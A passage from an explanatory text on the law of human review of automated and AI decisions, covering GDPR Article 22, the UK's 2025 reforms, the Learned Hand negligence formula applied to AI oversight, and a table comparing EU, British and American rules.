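Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. It covers decisions that have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

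The organisation cannot refuse a review on the grounds that it would cost more than the decision is worth. It must normally provide the review for free, but it may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules let organisations make significant decisions automatically in many more circumstances, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and still provide human intervention if asked.

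In the example of the claimant who disputes a £40 benefit cut, a review costs £100. If the decision was automated, one in five disputed decisions is wrong, and reviewers correct 80% of mistakes, the review is worth £6.40 on average, and the ratio of cost to benefit is about 16. Under a pure cost test, the office could refuse the review even if the disproportion factor, F, were 10, but data protection law would not allow it to refuse.

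This protection also has large gaps. The chemical company's pipe scans are not decisions about a person, so the right does not cover them. It also does not help people who do not ask for a review. And it applies only to solely automated decisions, which in Britain means those with no meaningful human involvement. If an official genuinely considers each case before the decision is made, the office does not owe a second review under these rules.

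In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This makes it harder for two companies to avoid the right by splitting a decision between them.

### Negligence and the American formula

Under section 47 of the 1974 Act, a worker injured by an AI error cannot sue for breach of the Act's general duties. They would normally have to sue in negligence and show that the employer failed to take reasonable care.

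American courts sometimes define reasonable care with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, uses the formula to examine human oversight.

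The formula is close to the review inequality with F at 1. The main difference is that P × L is the whole expected loss, while a reviewer prevents only the share they catch, so a fair comparison multiplies P × L by the detection rate, d. The formula also sets a weaker standard than ALARP. In the million-scan example, reviewing the medium-risk scans cost 2.2 times as much as the harm it prevented. Skipping those reviews would not be negligent under the formula, but it would break a safety duty with F at 3.

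Htin argues that the formula fails when an AI system detects patterns that people cannot see. If a hospital uses a system because it finds tumours that doctors miss, doctors cannot verify each result. The burden B then approaches infinity, and the hospital may escape liability.

More accurately, the detection rate approaches zero. The doctor can still look at the scan for £25, but looking achieves nothing. This suggests that the hospital should have spent the money on something else, such as a follow-up test, whereas calling the burden infinite suggests that nobody could have done anything.

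Htin's own proposals are mostly of that kind. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's role properly, for example by having judges record their reasoning before they see an AI system's risk score. They would also have to train staff for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems were robust, and both would have to monitor the systems in use and report failures. If an AI system caused unexplained harm, the court would presume the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would move American negligence law closer to section 40 of the British Act, which already puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

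Htin warns that without such changes, the reviewer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. A firm that can shift blame to its reviewers has less reason to ask whether they could have caught the error.

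The laws differ in whom they make responsible for review, when it has to happen and whether cost is a defence:

| Law | Who must provide review or oversight | When | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider designs it in and the deployer assigns people | While the system is in use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned, though oversight must be proportionate |
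| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | The deployer, with at least two people | Before acting on a match | No, unless legislation lifts the rule as disproportionate |
| British safety law | The employer, if review is a reasonably practicable way to reduce a risk | Before the harm can happen | Yes, if grossly disproportionate |
| EU data protection law | The organisation responsible for the decision | On request, after a significant decision made solely by computer | No |
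| British data protection law | The organisation responsible for the decision | On request, after a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No |
| American negligence law, under the Hand formula | Anyone whose duty of care calls for it | A court decides after the harm | Yes, with F at 1 |
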